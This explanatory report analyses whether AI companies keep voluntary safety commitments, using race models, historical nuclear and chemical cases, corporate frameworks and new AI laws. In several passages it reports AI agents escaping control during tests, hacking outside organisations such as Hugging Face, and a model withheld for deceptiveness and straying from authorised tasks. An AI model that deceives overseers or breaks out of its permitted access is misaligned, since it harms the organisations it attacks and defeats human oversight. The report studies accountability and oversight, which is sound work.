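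Repeated dealings also help commitments hold, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out. Suppose the firms play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each stops being careful for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheat gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Keeping the promise is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. If each firm takes an extra round to notice cheating, that chance has to be at least 58 per cent.

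Fudenberg and Koh find a similar problem when firms can hide their internal progress. At moderate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if each firm finds out about the other's work soon enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could help firms find out sooner.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices added to the player's risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The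 researchers had not planned these last analyses in advance, and players in an online game risk far less than an AI company does, so the result is only suggestive.

### Reputation, customers and cover

In practice F often comes from customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which an unsafe developer may be found out and then sells nothing. But Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge how safe a complex AI system is. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Insurers can do some of the customers' checking, as they did for American reactors, but only if they cover the losses that matter.

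A shared reputation gives an industry a reason to act together. In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, according to King and Lenox. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so every company had a stake in the others' conduct.

But weak performers may join a scheme to avoid scrutiny, as with Responsible Care, and the other members may find it hard to discipline them. When King and Lenox wrote, the chemical association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its codes, and competition law limited the penalties that rival companies could agree to impose on each other. A member could also leave to avoid a serious penalty.

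The threat of regulation can make abandoning a voluntary commitment less attractive. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, finds that effective schemes rely on pressure groups or the threat of government action to discipline members, and often on outside checks. DNA suppliers and flu researchers had good reason to fear new laws if they did nothing. But once a government has plainly lost interest in regulating, the same promise becomes easier to break.

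### A model where voluntary commitments win

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes conditions under which voluntary commitments do better than punishing all unsafe behaviour. In a simulated population of 100 developers, pairs race through about 100 rounds of work towards a large prize. A developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and work 1.5 times as fast. Skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's own winnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

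Two careless developers earn about 1.5 times as much per round as two careful ones if they avoid disaster. Carelessness therefore leaves the pair better off when 1.5 × (1 − the risk of disaster) is more than 1, which is true when the risk is below about 33 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, both would do better by being careful, but competition pushes them to skip precautions. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without any rules.

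Punishing every careless developer can help when the risk is moderate, but when the risk is low it stops risk-taking that would have been beneficial, and a regulator may not know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues instead model a system in which any two developers can agree to be safe, and only those that agree and then cheat are penalised, by being slowed down. A developer that refuses to commit goes unpunished, but it gains no head start, because a rival that would have kept an agreement then skips precautions too. Most developers refuse and race when the risk is low, and most are careful when it is higher. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher down as much as the cheat, some developers commit and cheat anyway.

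Developers enter these commitments voluntarily, but once two developers have agreed, one of them or an outside institution enforces the agreement. This makes the commitments more like an Additional Protocol than a company's public pledge.

The model also assumes that cheating is always detected and that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. It therefore counts speed as good for society in a race with a 30 per cent chance of disaster. If a disaster could kill bystanders, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and letting careless developers opt out would look much worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that race models of this kind mostly assume that the winner takes everything, which may not be true of real AI markets.

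### How well do the historical cases fit?

The table below scores the main cases on outside checks, public results, penalties and whether keeping the commitment was in the party's interest anyway. The scores are rough judgements. The table includes some binding commitments because the inequality should apply to them too.

| Commitment | Outside checks | Public results | Penalties | Self-interest | Outcome | Fit |
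|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's peaceful-use promise for CIRUS (binding) | None | No | Weak | Against | Broken, though India disputed it | Good |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes, for large tests | Yes | Rivals could resume | Mixed | Collapsed | **Poor** |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 (binding) | Yes, from abroad | Yes | Rivals could resume | For | Kept | Good |
| Test moratoria since the 1990s | Yes, except very small tests | Yes | Weak | For | Kept so far | Good |
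| Short-range warhead withdrawals, 1991 | None | No | None | For, at first | Largely kept | Good |
| Iraq's safeguards agreement (binding) | Declared sites only | Little | Weak before 1991 | Against | Broken | Good |
| North Korea's safeguards agreement (binding) | Yes | Partly | Weak | Against | Broken | Good |
| Soviet promise on germ weapons (binding) | None | No | Weak | Against | Broken | Good |
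| Destruction of declared chemical weapons (binding) | Yes | Totals only | Moderate | Mostly for | Kept, but late | Good |
| INPO's standards | Yes | No | Strong, through the insurer and the NRC | For | Largely kept | Good |
| Japan's severe accident measures | Little | Little | None | Mixed | Carried out, but too narrow | **Poor** |
| American severe accident guidelines | None until 2011 | No | None | Mixed | Adopted, then neglected | Good |
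| Responsible Care on emissions, before 2005 | None | Emissions yes, grades no | Weak | Against | Failed | **Partial** |
| DNA suppliers' screening protocol | Little | No | Weak | Mixed | Mostly kept by members | **Poor** |
| Biologists' pauses of 1974 and 2012 | Informal | Yes | Loss of funding or standing | For, briefly | Kept | Good |

Outside checks did not stop parties from breaking commitments they badly wanted to break. Inspectors caught North Korea breaking its commitments (a high p in the inequality), but it had too little to lose (a small F).

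The 1958 moratorium fits poorly because its scores are close to the 1963 treaty's, and that treaty has lasted more than 60 years. The treaty exempted underground tests, which made it much easier to keep, and required notice before withdrawal. These two terms seem to have mattered more than p or F.

Japan's reactor operators did roughly what they had promised, but they had promised too little. The inequality can help predict whether a company will keep a promise, but it can't show whether the promise covers the right danger, which was the bigger problem at Fukushima.

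DNA screening has lasted better than the scores would predict, even though a supplier could save money by skipping it. Fear of ruining the whole market may explain this, but a similar fear did little to cut the chemical industry's emissions.

Public reporting is a poor predictor of whether a voluntary program succeeds. INPO did well while keeping its results private, and Responsible Care failed to reduce chemical plants' emissions even though the plants had to report them publicly. The emissions figures were hard to use because a fair comparison had to account for each plant's size and line of business.

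Self-interest predicts the outcomes best, but this is partly because it is the easiest factor to score in hindsight. Once a country has kept a promise, people can easily assume that the promise suited it. The score is more convincing when evidence of self-interest predates the promise. For example, President Bush wanted short-range weapons under firmer control before he made his 1991 pledge.

### The cases nobody remembers

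The sample is also skewed, because a reactor meltdown leads to inquiries and books, while a company that keeps a promise for 30 years usually attracts neither. Suppose 80 of 100 voluntary schemes work. If historians study all 20 failures but only 10 of the successes, two thirds of the cases in their books will be failures, although only a fifth of the schemes failed.

Secrecy can make an unverified promise look sound because nobody has discovered the breach. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the ban on biological weapons might still seem like an example of trust that worked.

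The way governments and companies choose between voluntary and binding measures makes binding rules look more effective than they are. They often settle for a promise because they can't agree on a rule, so voluntary measures get many of the hardest problems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that no outside authority can force states to comply, and that governments mostly have to rely on reciprocity. Binding rules often come after the parties have lost interest in what they are giving up, as happened with chemical weapons. The realistic alternative to a promise like the 1991 withdrawals was probably no agreement at all.

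## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for dangers before releasing them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covered the same issues. There were eight commitments:

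1. Have staff and outsiders attack the models to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Developers call this red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop ways to identify sound and images made by AI.
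6. Publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

The version of the commitments that the first seven companies made covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than a rival's best without having to publish a report on it.

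### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on these eight commitments, which they broke into 30 yes-or-no questions using the commitments' own wording. They then looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

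OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 52 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Results on some of the other questions varied widely:

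| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
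| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies kept the promises that were already in their interest. All 16 published a report on what a model can do, which is unsurprising because such a report also serves as advertising.

But the study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ considerably from what they did. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security that never described it would score zero for protecting its weights, yet it might have kept quiet for a good reason, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

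The scoring could also be generous. The average score for identifying AI-made sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no models that produce either and got full marks automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments did not define how much was enough.

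An average of 52 per cent therefore means that after more than a year, an outsider could confirm only about half of the companies' promises. The companies may have kept some of the others too. The scores also don't measure how much of the confirmed work the companies would have done without a pledge.

Journalists and independent researchers found out a little more about what companies did. In July 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report software flaws, but not to report tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The White House text listed a model's ability to copy itself as something to test for, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do so. Meta replied that it tested whether models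 could carry out cyberattacks unaided, which could be a precursor to copying themselves.

OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week. One insider told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI did test the model, as it had promised, but the commitments set no minimum for how long or thorough the tests should be.

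### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. This group was more international than the White House group and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

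Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, shows how such thresholds work. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that the policy borrows its levels from the biosafety rules of American laboratories. A model at level 2 might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Before releasing a level 3 model, the company must guard the weights more closely and block dangerous answers. If it can't do so in time, it must weaken the model or postpone the release.

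At least ten of the 16 signatories had published a framework or a draft of one by the deadline, the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before they signed in Seoul, and Naver followed later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the last few days before the deadline. xAI published a draft that covered only future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six. Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline.

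That is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty, and the promise was easy to check because anyone could see whether a document existed. The harder part of the Seoul pledge was to hold back a model that crossed a threshold. The companies set their own thresholds and judged whether their models had crossed them, so outsiders have had little chance of catching a breach.

### Models released before their safety reports

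Several companies published safety information about their models only after releasing them. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its safety report more than three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 and published a short summary of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published no safety report on it until late August.

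Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available, though the public could already use the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. This was probably within the wording of the White House commitments, which covered only models beyond the existing frontier. xAI had never signed those commitments. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which asked for transparency but did not require a report on the day of release.

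The wording let each company claim it had kept its word, as did the wording of India's promise to use its reactor peacefully. Google has the weakest claim of the three. It promised in 2023 to publish reports on significant new public releases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly one. But the commitment set no deadline, so Google could say its report was merely late.

Companies have also been slow to report incidents. In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test of its hacking ability. Google disclosed this in September, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic did better, announcing in July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, though it didn't name them.

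### Companies rewrite their own frameworks

A company that finds a promise too expensive can change it, and the three developers with the oldest frameworks have all loosened theirs.

Google DeepMind added a condition in February 2025, saying that it might not adopt the measures in its framework unless other developers adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also removed persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, from the risks its framework tracked.

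In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from the most sophisticated insiders. It then released the model under the level 3 rules as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise it had held since 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which gave outsiders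 more to examine.

OpenAI also fell short on a promise of computing power. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of what it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Former staff told Fortune that the team never received close to that much. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

The companies gave competition as their main reason for loosening their frameworks, and the pressure is real. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A promise that depends on what rivals do can also be sensible. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 depended on each side's restraint, but each could detect the other's large tests. An AI company can see which models a rival has released, but usually not which ones it is training or how well it guards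 them. The company may therefore relax its own safeguards because of a mistaken guess about its rival.

The frameworks were most useful as a public record, because critics could compare the old and new versions line by line. But nobody outside the companies could stop the changes.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have also taken commercial risks for the sake of safety. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that someone might be able to use the company's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though rivals were about to release their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

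In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That alarmed officials in Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement.

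On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

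This is strong evidence that a company's internal standards can stop a finished product. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and the delay gave competitors an opportunity. But OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to be careful. Two months earlier it had admitted that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another such incident could have been very expensive. The delay did limited damage, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

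On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. The delay covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

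The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that Anthropic's other research would continue during the pause, though he thinks the group's model slightly understates the delay. The forecasters want AI companies to pause this research altogether, so they are not neutral judges of a smaller measure, but they welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction.

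Six weeks is how long one large training run will be delayed, while two to three days is how much later AI in general might become dangerous. Neither figure measures what Anthropic does with the time. If its engineers use the six weeks to fix a security flaw that a thief could have used to steal the model's weights, the delay could do far more good than putting off dangerous AI by three days.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop better ones. AI now does much of the work of AI research, so waiting could slow the process by which each model speeds up the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this promise throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only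 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. That estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician who wants the AI race stopped, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that, in this analogy, Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85 kilometres an hour.

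These cases show that companies will sometimes give up time and probably money for safety. They are weaker evidence about whether companies keep promises. No pledge obliged Anthropic to delay its training run in November, and nine months earlier the company had dropped its promise to stop in such circumstances. The delay was the company's own choice, so the company can also end it.

### The accord of September 2026

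On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved its model, six companies signed a one-page document at the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump signed too. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four duties that each company accepted:

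1. Run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. The controls must cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to make the same check.
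4. Give an independent committee of the board of directors the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The accord goes further than the earlier pledges by obliging every signatory to bring in an outsider. The White House commitments included some outside red-teaming but no system for checking whether companies kept them.

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for them. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the commitments of 2023, though at first outsiders can check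 only that the teams and auditors exist.

The accord also does not explain what makes a control "robust" or who decides. Each company picks its own auditor, and there is no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may settle some of this later. None of the four duties requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

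The auditor also assesses only whether the controls are operating as the company intends, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Certification under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, had a similar weakness.

The accord also lacks the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, a threshold above which companies would refuse to train or release a model. Its signatories did agree to fix any problems they found.

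Some important companies are missing from the accord. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the White House and Seoul commitments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks what would happen if a new developer caught up with the leading companies and ignored the accord. Courts might treat the accord as the standard of care expected of any company, but that would take years of lawsuits.

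Cato likes the accord's flexibility and thinks regulators could punish a company that breaks its commitments for deceiving the public. But it objects that the document doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short, which could be anything from a fine to an effective ban. This uncertainty might frighten companies into complying, but it also makes it unclear what they must do to comply. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The signatories accepted that turning the four duties into law might make sense.

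## Which AI safety duties are binding, and are they enforced?

The White House accord is voluntary, but the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed AI safety laws that bind frontier developers. Nuclear reactors need a licence, but none of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The European law requires developers to test their most powerful models. The state laws mostly require each company to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it.

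| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| **Who has the main duties** | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Much the same |
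| **What they must test** | The model, including attempts to make it misbehave | Whatever their own framework promises | Whatever their own framework promises | Whatever their own framework promises |
| **What they must publish** | A summary of the training content | The framework, and a report with each new model | The framework | The framework, and a report with each new model |
| **Who checks** | The EU's AI Office | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue | A state office | An outside auditor, once a year |
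| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

### Europe's duty to test

The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵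 computing operations to train.

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run. A voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still evaluate any of its models that pose systemic risk, but it has to show in another way that it has complied with the Act.

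Companies that follow the code must normally bring in independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already shown to comply, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exemption could matter a good deal as long as few people outside the companies know how to test frontier models.

Under the code, companies send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only if that would help assess or reduce the risk. So Europe has made evaluations mandatory but left most of the results private, much as governments did with nuclear safeguards.

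### The first European inquiries

The AI Office could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

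The office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged the material insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. A formal request has more force than an invitation to share documents, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores it or gives a misleading answer.

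On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not fined any developer under these rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. A Commission official told journalists that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree, and no court has ruled on the question. If the lawyers are right, Europe's testing duty has a large gap, since a model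 can do serious harm before it goes on the market.

Staffing is another constraint. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself, and the Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use those powers against American companies while President Trump threatens to retaliate over the EU's technology fines.

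### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", those that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the European one. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish and comply with a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. Major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but according to the law, some of their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public, so the legislature made the practice mandatory.

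The law does not set the thresholds or define a good test. Suppose one company promises three months of outside testing of whether its model can help with biological weapons, and another promises a week of testing by its own staff. Both can comply. If the first company then tests for only two months, it has broken the law, even though it tested far more than the second.

A large developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and stating how far outsiders took part in them. The deadline addresses the delays of 2025, when Google and xAI released models weeks before their safety reports. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

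SB 53 requires a company to follow its current framework, but the company can still weaken that framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state cannot reject the change.

The rules on reporting incidents are narrow too. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts only if this causes death or injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

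OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But it makes an exception for tests designed to bring out that behaviour, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception applies.

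Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 so far. The nearest thing to a public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework required extra safeguards at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work alone for long periods. The dispute shows a difficulty in enforcing rules that a company writes for itself, because the company can word them loosely and a prosecutor then has to prove what they meant.

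### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles California's law. Large developers must publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state has already opened a register for them. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, so New York, like California, lets the developer decide whether to release such a model.

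Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside audits. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, a duty with no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country.

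An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results, but the audit does not evaluate the model itself, so a company with weak tests could still pass. Still, audits should catch the kind of neglect that American reactor operators showed with their severe accident guidelines.

### How consumer law reaches a voluntary promise

A promise can also become enforceable without any AI statute. American consumer law forbids businesses from deceiving the public. If a company falsely advertises that it tests its models in secure conditions, a regulator can sue over the false statement, even though no law required the tests.

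The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, considers a company's statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who interpret it reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices that cause substantial harm, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it.

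The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2012 Facebook accepted a binding order that required it to keep them. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it often needs two cases to impose a fine, and Facebook's were seven years apart.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It had begun the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. But a subpoena lets investigators compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which outsiders could not do when they scored companies on the 2023 White House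 commitments.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to his complaint, as described in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI had assured people that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, but it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face.

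International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so it could help people who never used OpenAI's products or read its assurances.

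OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts can also count each misleading message as a violation. In 2020, a California court ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeal court reduced this to $302 million.

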